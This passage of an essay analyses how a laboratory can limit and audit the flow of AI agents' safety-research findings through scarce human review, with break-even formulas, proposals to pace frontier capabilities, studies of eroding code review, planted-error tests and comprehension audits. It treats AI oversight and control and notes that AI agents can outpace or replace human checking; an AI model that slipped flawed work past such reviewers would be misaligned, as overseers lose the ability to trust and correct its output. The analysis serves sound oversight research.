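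Both studies used problems with measurable scores, and safety research of that kind is the easiest to exempt from a tight limit. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are less tidy. The studies therefore show that limiting all safety research would sacrifice valuable progress, but they provide much less evidence about what would be lost by limiting only the research that people must judge.

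### Why the loss may be smaller than it looks

Many of the findings that a throttle holds back would have added little. When Anthropic didn't give its agents different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. A team that reviewed the best of these would lose much less than the number of unreviewed methods suggests. In the earlier example, AI ranking placed six of the week's ten important findings in the top 12, so the team reviewed 6% of all findings but 60% of the important ones.

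*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a broader reason to doubt that more AI output means more safety. It argues that structural barriers, not a lack of intelligence, are the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes the assumption that alignment research is limited mainly by AI capability and will therefore speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from that assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

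Limited review capacity is one such barrier. In six months, the agents in the running example would produce 5,200 findings and the team would review 312. If the laboratory also lacks people to turn findings into safeguards, test those safeguards and decide whether to delay a model, most of the other 4,888 findings would have no effect even without a limit on the agents' output.

Anthropic's recent experience fits this argument. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company said in November 2026 that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. At least some of that work seems to have been held up because staff lacked time. The example is not conclusive, because capable AI may have found many of the issues.

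The argument works less well for the August experiment. Chen and colleagues say the slow step in such work is a human researcher proposing a method, running the experiment and checking the result. Agents did most of this themselves, and human guidance didn't improve their methods. Institutional capacity probably matters more when someone has to decide whether to trust a method in a deployed model. The position paper therefore supports limiting what people can act on more than it supports slowing the agents. It also supports hiring and training reviewers, because slowing the agents only rations the capacity a laboratory already has.

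### When using an unreviewed finding pays

A laboratory can compare the benefit of using a finding with the harm it would do if it were wrong. Suppose a share *p* of findings is flawed, a sound finding is worth *v* to the people who use it, and a flawed one costs them *h*. Using an unreviewed finding gains (1 − *p*)*v* − *ph* on average, which is positive when

*h*/*v* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the running example, 10% of findings are flawed, so the break-even ratio is 9. A finding is worth using unreviewed if a flawed one would do less than nine times as much harm as a sound one would do good. The ratio falls quickly as the share of flawed findings rises. It would be 2.6 at the 28% rate of integrity problems that reviewers reported in Analemma's papers, and 1 if half of all findings were flawed.

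Careful review, which catches 80% of flaws, raises the break-even ratio from 9 to 45. Above 45, even a reviewed finding does more harm than good on average, so the laboratory needs stronger evidence than one review.

#### Delay

The ratio of 9 is the break-even point between using a finding now and never using it. That comparison fits the 188 findings a week that get no review, but the team can wait for a verdict on the other 12. If a finding loses 10% of its value during the wait, using it now gains 0.9*v* − 0.1*h*, and using it after review gains 0.81*v* − 0.02*h*, assuming reviewers never reject a sound finding. Using it now is then better only if *h*/*v* is below about 1.1. If the finding would lose half its value, because somebody needs the answer this week, that threshold rises to about 5.6.

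A team should therefore be less willing to use a finding before it is reviewed if the review is coming soon. It also shouldn't promise reviews it will never do, since colleagues might wait for them.

#### Reversibility

An error does more harm the longer it stays in use. If it takes *u* hours to undo and wastes *l* hours a week for *t* weeks, the total loss is *h* = *u* + *lt*. Suppose a finding saves 10 hours if it is right (*v* = 10), but wastes 5 hours a week and takes 10 hours to undo if it is wrong. A team that notices the error after two weeks loses 20 hours in total, so *h*/*v* is 2. A team that notices after 26 weeks loses 140 hours, and the ratio is 14, even though the error was just as easy to undo. Before calling a use reversible, a laboratory should be able to say what would reveal an error and roughly when.

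#### Correlated errors

If harms add up, correlated errors make the worst weeks worse but don't change the average result. Correlation matters much more when a decision relies on several findings as backups for each other. Suppose a safeguard fails only if two findings are both wrong, and each is wrong 10% of the time. With independent errors, both are wrong 1% of the time, and the break-even ratio for the decision is 99. With a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong 2.8% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 35. If the two always fail together, the ratio is 9 again, and the second finding adds no protection.

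### Three uses of the same finding

The table applies the rule to a hint, a change in training and a decision to deploy. The values are invented and given in hours of work, with other losses converted to equivalent hours.

| Use | Worth if sound | Cost if flawed | *h*/*v* | Unreviewed use pays if the flawed share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint for the next experiment | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 67% |
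| Change to a training method, with the flaw caught in testing | 100 | 400 | 4 | 20% |
| The same change, with the flaw found after release | 100 | 3,000 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Evidence that a model is safe to deploy | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A hint from an unreliable agent is still worth using, because the next experiment tests it. In the August study, agents read one another's unreviewed results on a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in an experiment on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to perfect behavior instead of 23.3%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly luck, but it suggests that making agents wait for human approval before learning from each other would slow them down.

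Discouraging hints are more dangerous than encouraging ones. If an agent wrongly reports that a method works, someone will try it and find that it doesn't. If it wrongly reports that no method of a certain kind can work, as one agent did in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, people may never run the experiment that would reveal the mistake. A team could let colleagues try any unreviewed hint but require a review before anyone abandons a line of research because of one.

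For a change to a training method, the result depends on how many flaws the laboratory catches before release. With the costs in the table, the average *h*/*v* falls below 9 only if testing catches at least 81% of the flawed changes. The tests would have to look for side effects as well as the intended improvement. A laboratory that relied on the capability check from the August study might release a model that had become noticeably worse at following instructions. Laboratories could safely try unreviewed methods on a separate copy of the model, but should review them before using them in the release version.

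Evidence that a model is safe to deploy should never go into use unreviewed. Even careful review leaves 2.2% of approved findings flawed, more than 20 times the 0.1% in the table. Bowkis and colleagues warn that undetected, correlated errors can add up to false confidence, and their warning applies most directly here. The team would need several kinds of evidence that don't depend on the same test or assumption, and reviewers who have checked that evidence for shared faults.

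Evidence that a model is dangerous calls for the opposite default. With the same numbers, a false alarm causes 1,000 hours of delay and a correct warning prevents a loss of 1,000,000, so a short pause is worthwhile even if almost all such warnings are false. Carlsmith notes that automated research could be valuable for producing evidence of danger even if it never solved the alignment problem. But agents that produce 200 findings a week could raise enough false alarms to stop deployment indefinitely. A laboratory could pause as soon as a serious warning arrives, review it before other findings, and resume if it is wrong.

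The weakness of this calculation is that somebody has to estimate *v* and *h*. The people running the agents have reason to overestimate the value of their findings, and much of the harm would fall on others. A laboratory should therefore set the ratio for each kind of use in advance rather than let each team argue for its own finding. For deployment, *h* includes harm to the public, which a company may be tempted to leave out.

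### Slowing capabilities research too

These trade-offs become easier if capabilities research slows down too, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI is advancing much faster because it helps to build its successors, and that it could outrun developers' ability to understand it unless they control this process. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are capable enough to do so, and he believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

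This plan slows capabilities research to give safety researchers more time. Throttling only safety research does the reverse, because capabilities research continues while safety work slows.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. The Straits Times reports that Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and says it may lengthen it.

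AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The government would also set minimums for how companies allocate their computing and adjust them as AI becomes more capable. It would measure capabilities itself, preferably with some private tests that companies could not easily train for, and outside evaluators could test models that companies use only internally.

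The invented case from earlier illustrates what these periods would achieve. The next model takes 25 weeks to build without the newest model's help and 12.5 weeks with it. This doubling in speed is realistic. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The safety team wants to review 300 findings before the next model is ready.

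| Waiting period for capabilities research | Weeks until the next model | Findings reviewed by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 150 |
| 14 days | 13.5 | 162 |
| 60 days | 16.8 | 201 |
| 90 days | 18.9 | 227 |
| 9 months | 25 | 300 |

A waiting period adds only half its length to the total, because capabilities research continues at the slower speed during the wait. These figures are too optimistic, because older models would still provide some help. Anthropic's 14-day wait would give the example team time for 12 more reviews.

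In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost absurdly small. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the offer amounts to slowing to 85, whereas he wants the car to stop. Anthropic calls the period a first small step and an experiment.

The table leaves out one advantage of a waiting period. Safety researchers could use a new model immediately, because Anthropic's commitment covers only research aimed at improving capabilities. They might have it check other agents' findings or replicate experiments while capabilities researchers waited. But safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research. The April experiment was safety research, but it also involved looking for ways to make a model better at chat, mathematics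 and coding. A company could use such work to get around the rule.

Limits on computing raise the same problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the computing used for research and training, to guard against sudden dangers such as misalignment, and a progressive tax for harms that grow gradually. Unless the cap exempted safety research, it would slow that work too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, instead proposes that if automated AI research reached a dangerous threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A laboratory short of reviewers could use some of those resources to improve its checking.

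Slowing capabilities would also delay benefits such as new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labor, as Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, especially if governments regulate badly, but they support preparing for it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, would probably go further and slow down now. He says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should keep to a slower pace until they have the security and risk management to stop when it matters.

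### If rivals and governments will not slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez argues that even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez also says that OpenAI released Astra after testers told the company they couldn't establish whether it was safe.

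Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed Amodei's September essay, but governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. China therefore has little reason to see a slowdown on these terms as a neutral safety measure.

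The AI Futures Project has also proposed that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says a US AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to get without weakening the rules. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft.

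Political will could change. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that there are many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale, and that governments have leverage because frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. He is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreement, but more hopeful about the former.

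A safety team can't count on such an agreement arriving in time. If capabilities research continues at full speed, delay does more harm, so *v* rises for findings that people need soon. The team should then let agents and colleagues use more unreviewed hints and try more unreviewed methods on separate copies of a model.

Competition changes the answer much less for evidence that a model is safe to deploy. It gives a company more to gain from an early release but doesn't make the evidence more reliable. If competition doubled *v* in the table, *h*/*v* would fall from 1,000 to 500, still far above the 45 at which one careful review is enough. A company might also argue that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, so its own release would add less harm. Together, these arguments would have to reduce the ratio about 22-fold to justify relying on a single review, and every competitor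 could make the same arguments.

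## Checking whether the limit works

The limit can stop working while the queue still looks normal, because rushed reviews shorten the wait. The safety team in the running example therefore has to measure both the queue and how thoroughly reviewers check the work.

| What goes wrong | Why the queue still looks fine | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve faster | Waiting times fall | Minutes of active checking per review |
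| Exemptions multiply | The limited queue stays short | Share of findings in use that were exempt from the limit |
| People use findings before review | Nothing in the queue changes | Citations of unreviewed findings in reports, code and training plans |
| Findings grow while the cap stays fixed | The number admitted stays at 12 | Reviewer hours per finding |

Review time per finding can stay the same even as findings grow and reviewers hurry. If findings double in size, through bundling or otherwise, and reviewers still spend five hours on each, every experiment gets half the attention. The team should therefore also record review time per claim or experiment.

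Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much checking reviewers do. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, although the typical pull request was no smaller. The time to complete a review rose about 3.5-fold, probably because pull requests waited longer. That figure alone might have suggested that the reviewers were becoming more careful. The reviewers may have had good reasons to trust the agents more, but approval rates and comment counts cannot show whether they did.

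The team also has to count human judgments separately from other activity that looks like review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. When people took part, they were often giving the agent instructions rather than evaluating its work. Breaking the figures down by source also helps. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), contributors who owned little of a project's code got AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, whereas a probation scheme is supposed to give less established contributors more scrutiny.

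### What happened to review as output grew

Bodkin and colleagues' study of open-source AI projects compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. It covered 2,135 projects from 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. It counted the reviews and comments each pull request received from people other than its author in the eight weeks after it was opened. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use, such as a signature that a coding tool adds. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

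| Source of the pull request | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| 42 accounts with at least 300 merged in some quarter | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

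People still reviewed most pull requests from ordinary accounts, but commented less than half as often per line as before. Part of that drop comes from larger pull requests. Among reviewed pull requests without detected AI use, the average size grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. Comment counts also leave out careful reviews that found nothing wrong.

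The decline in review rate for the 42 high-volume accounts is harder to explain away, though the rate fell only to about 44% in projects that were active throughout. The gap between pull requests with and without AI use is less certain, because it disappears when the study weights projects by contributors instead of pull requests.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote laboratory staff. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people there still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now have to ask another copy of Astra to read it. Bodkin and colleagues chose these few remarks to support their argument, and the remarks don't establish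 how common the experience is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

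| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still completed about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. Meanwhile, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

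Little of this showed up in merge and revert rates. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that review stayed thorough. Lenient reviewers merge more bad changes, so the merge rate can stay stable even if changes get worse and review gets laxer. In the running example, where 10% of findings are flawed, careful reviewers approve 92% of what they read and hurried ones approve 98%. At 12 reviews a week, careful reviewers reject about one finding a week and hurried ones about one a month.

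Reverts depend on somebody noticing a fault, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less of the code. A fault that makes the software harder to maintain may never lead to a revert. The revert rate can also fall because the number of pull requests grows faster than people's ability to find the bad ones.

Waiting times at the company were also misleading. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that figure then fell. For pull requests that a person had reviewed with comments, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above its earlier level of 63. The overall figure improved because the company let more pull requests skip review with comments, partly through automatic approval.

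However, some evidence suggests that people who do review AI-written work may examine it closely, even as a smaller share of the total gets such review. At the same company, AI-labeled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than the same authors' other work, after adjusting for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from humans, although all five agents' work was merged faster on average.

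Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to eliminate the difficulty of keeping up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that it does. The study could not establish cause and effect, and the interviews suggest that some people adopted AI review because they were already overloaded.

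### Planting known errors

A team can directly test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them findings with known errors. Someone outside the review team takes a thoroughly verified finding, introduces one error and sends it through the normal queue. Reviewers know that such tests happen but not which findings are tests. After the verdict, that person withdraws the finding so that nobody can use it.

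In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) suggest planting errors such as test data that leaked into the training set, an unsuitable statistical test or a reversed sign. The laboratory should also plant mistakes its own agents have made. It should check why reviewers rejected each finding, since they might reject it for an unrelated reason and miss the planted error.

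*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested the checks on its AI-written code with planted defects and with 69 changes that had no planted defects. The checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, 11 of them based on errors from the project's earlier analyses. A reviewer within the pipeline rejected 46 of the defects, 44 for the right reason. The AI models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most of the 69 changes, though most of their objections were about real weaknesses.

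Sound findings have to be part of the test because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan combine both results in a standard measure of discrimination,

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound findings rejected),

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of sound findings scores about 2.5. One who catches 90% but rejects 30% of sound findings scores only 1.8, despite catching more errors.

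Precise measurement takes many cases. Even with 100 flawed and 100 sound ones, *d*′ has a standard error of about 0.25. At five hours each, those 200 reviews would take the example team almost 17 weeks. Shorter exercises, such as a single analysis that takes half an hour to check, would reduce the total to 100 hours. The team could instead plant two errors a week in its normal queue, which would take 10 of its 60 hours a week. After 13 weeks it would have 26 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 15 percentage points. A second person could recheck a sample of the findings reviewers turned down, to monitor wrongful rejections.

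The result applies only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. If everyone on the team trusts a faulty test for deception, nobody will plant that fault. The catch rate may also be higher than in ordinary review, because people are better at spotting errors when errors are common. With two planted errors among 12 findings, about a quarter of what reviewers read is flawed instead of a tenth.

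### How checking skill fades

Reviewers with a good AI checker may do well on these tests while losing the ability to work without it. Gan and Gan model an organization that decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. When the checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organization pays for less practice. This leaves people less skilled if the checker fails.

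| Simulated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs and rates of forgetting. In the model, the checker replaces evidence people would otherwise supply, whereas some tools make expertise more valuable.

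The closest real evidence is an observational study of colonoscopies that Gan and Gan cite. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterward. Lost skill may not explain the whole difference, because the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

Retraining after a failure can't help with decisions people make before it takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period without practice, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To meet the required standard throughout, they must start with about 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³). A team without that reserve could postpone its most serious decisions while the checker is down. It could also reject more of the doubtful findings. In the simulation, allowing 20% false alarms instead of 5% raises the share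 of errors caught at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

Gan and Gan describe rules from other professions but don't recommend how often to test. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators must also pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

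A safety team could similarly require each reviewer to complete a few reviews every quarter without AI help, with planted errors among them. Nobody has measured how quickly research reviewers lose their skill, so the team should adjust the quarterly schedule once it has results. It should also test reviewers after any major change to its AI checker, and run the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's score falls, it may have started missing errors in newer work without anyone noticing.

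### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors with a fixed budget choose what to examine. They may pick work because it is important or new, because reviewers wrote unusually few comments on it, or at random, which lets them track trends. The auditors read the code and records before telling the people responsible about the audit, then schedule a meeting soon enough that those people don't have time to catch up on what they should already know.

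The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors must explain in depth how the work is designed, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They must also be familiar with the results and how they analyzed them. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one contributor must answer adequately on each important aspect. The contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field could.

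If they fail, they stop developing the work until they can show that they understand it. Until then, the laboratory also pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release anything and has to roll back affected releases. A review board hears appeals. Individuals should face no penalty, so that they have less reason to bluff.

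The paper uses an invented case to show what an audit could reveal. A team's software automatically picks the best of many training runs, and the team's lead says it excludes runs that stop early. In fact, the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could pick an unfinished run. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit, even though someone had reviewed every pull request and review times were normal.

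In another invented case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. The engineer can describe the problem but cannot justify discarding the first run. The team still passes the audit, because it tests understanding rather than scientific judgment. People can understand a finding well and still be wrong about it, so audits cannot replace review. The example team could also question its reviewers in the same way, by asking one to explain a finding they approved last week.

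Detecting rare failures also takes many audits. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the laboratory would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff 150 hours. Each audit would take about 45 auditor hours, three quarters of the time the example team's reviewers have in a week, so the laboratory would need other people to do the audits. Few outsiders have the expertise, and those who do may depend on the laboratory for income or access. No frontier laboratory has tried the method. Even a trial with no failures would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked the wrong questions.

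### Adjusting the limit

The example team can review its limit every 13 weeks, using the 26 errors it plants in that time. The weekly ceiling below includes the two findings planted each week, so a ceiling of 12 allows 10 real ones. The thresholds are illustrative, and a laboratory whose errors could do more harm should choose stricter ones.

| Planted errors caught | State of the queue | Change to the weekly ceiling |
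|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | Decisions within a week, with reviewer hours to spare | Raise by 2 |
| 20 or more | Decisions take longer than a week | Lower by 2 until the backlog clears |
| 20 or more | Decisions within a week, no hours to spare | No change |
| 17 to 19 | Any | No change, but study the errors missed |
| 16 or fewer | Any | Lower by 4 |

Suppose a new tool for rerunning experiments cuts the average careful review from five hours to four. Twelve reviews a week then take 48 of the team's 60 hours. Over the first quarter, reviewers catch 21 of the 26 planted errors and decide within a week, so the team raises the limit to 14 reviews a week.

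In the second quarter, reviewers have caught only 15 planted errors, so the team lowers the ceiling to 10. It would have raised the ceiling again if it had looked only at the queue, because the average review takes just two and a half hours and decisions come in half a week. Most of the missed errors were in the data-cleaning code, which the tool reruns without checking and reviewers had stopped reading. The team tells reviewers to check that code by hand.

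Reviewers read 156 real findings that quarter. If 10% were flawed and reviewers missed real errors as often as planted ones, they approved six or seven flawed findings. At the usual catch rate, they would have approved about three. The team therefore also has to recheck the approved findings that safeguards or training runs depend on. In the third quarter, reviews take four hours again, reviewers catch 22 errors, and the ceiling returns to 12.

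With these thresholds, chance alone would rarely cause a serious mistake. Reviewers whose true catch rate is 80% would catch 16 or fewer errors in about 2% of quarters. Reviewers whose true rate is 50% would catch 16 or fewer in about 92% of quarters, and 20 or more in fewer than 1%. If the rate fell only to 65%, the team would lower the ceiling less than half the time, so it should also look at the trend over several quarters.

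Lowering the limit restores the catch rate only if it fell because reviewers were rushing. If reviewers have lost skill, or agents have started making unfamiliar mistakes, the team would need to retrain them or bring in people with different expertise before raising the limit again.
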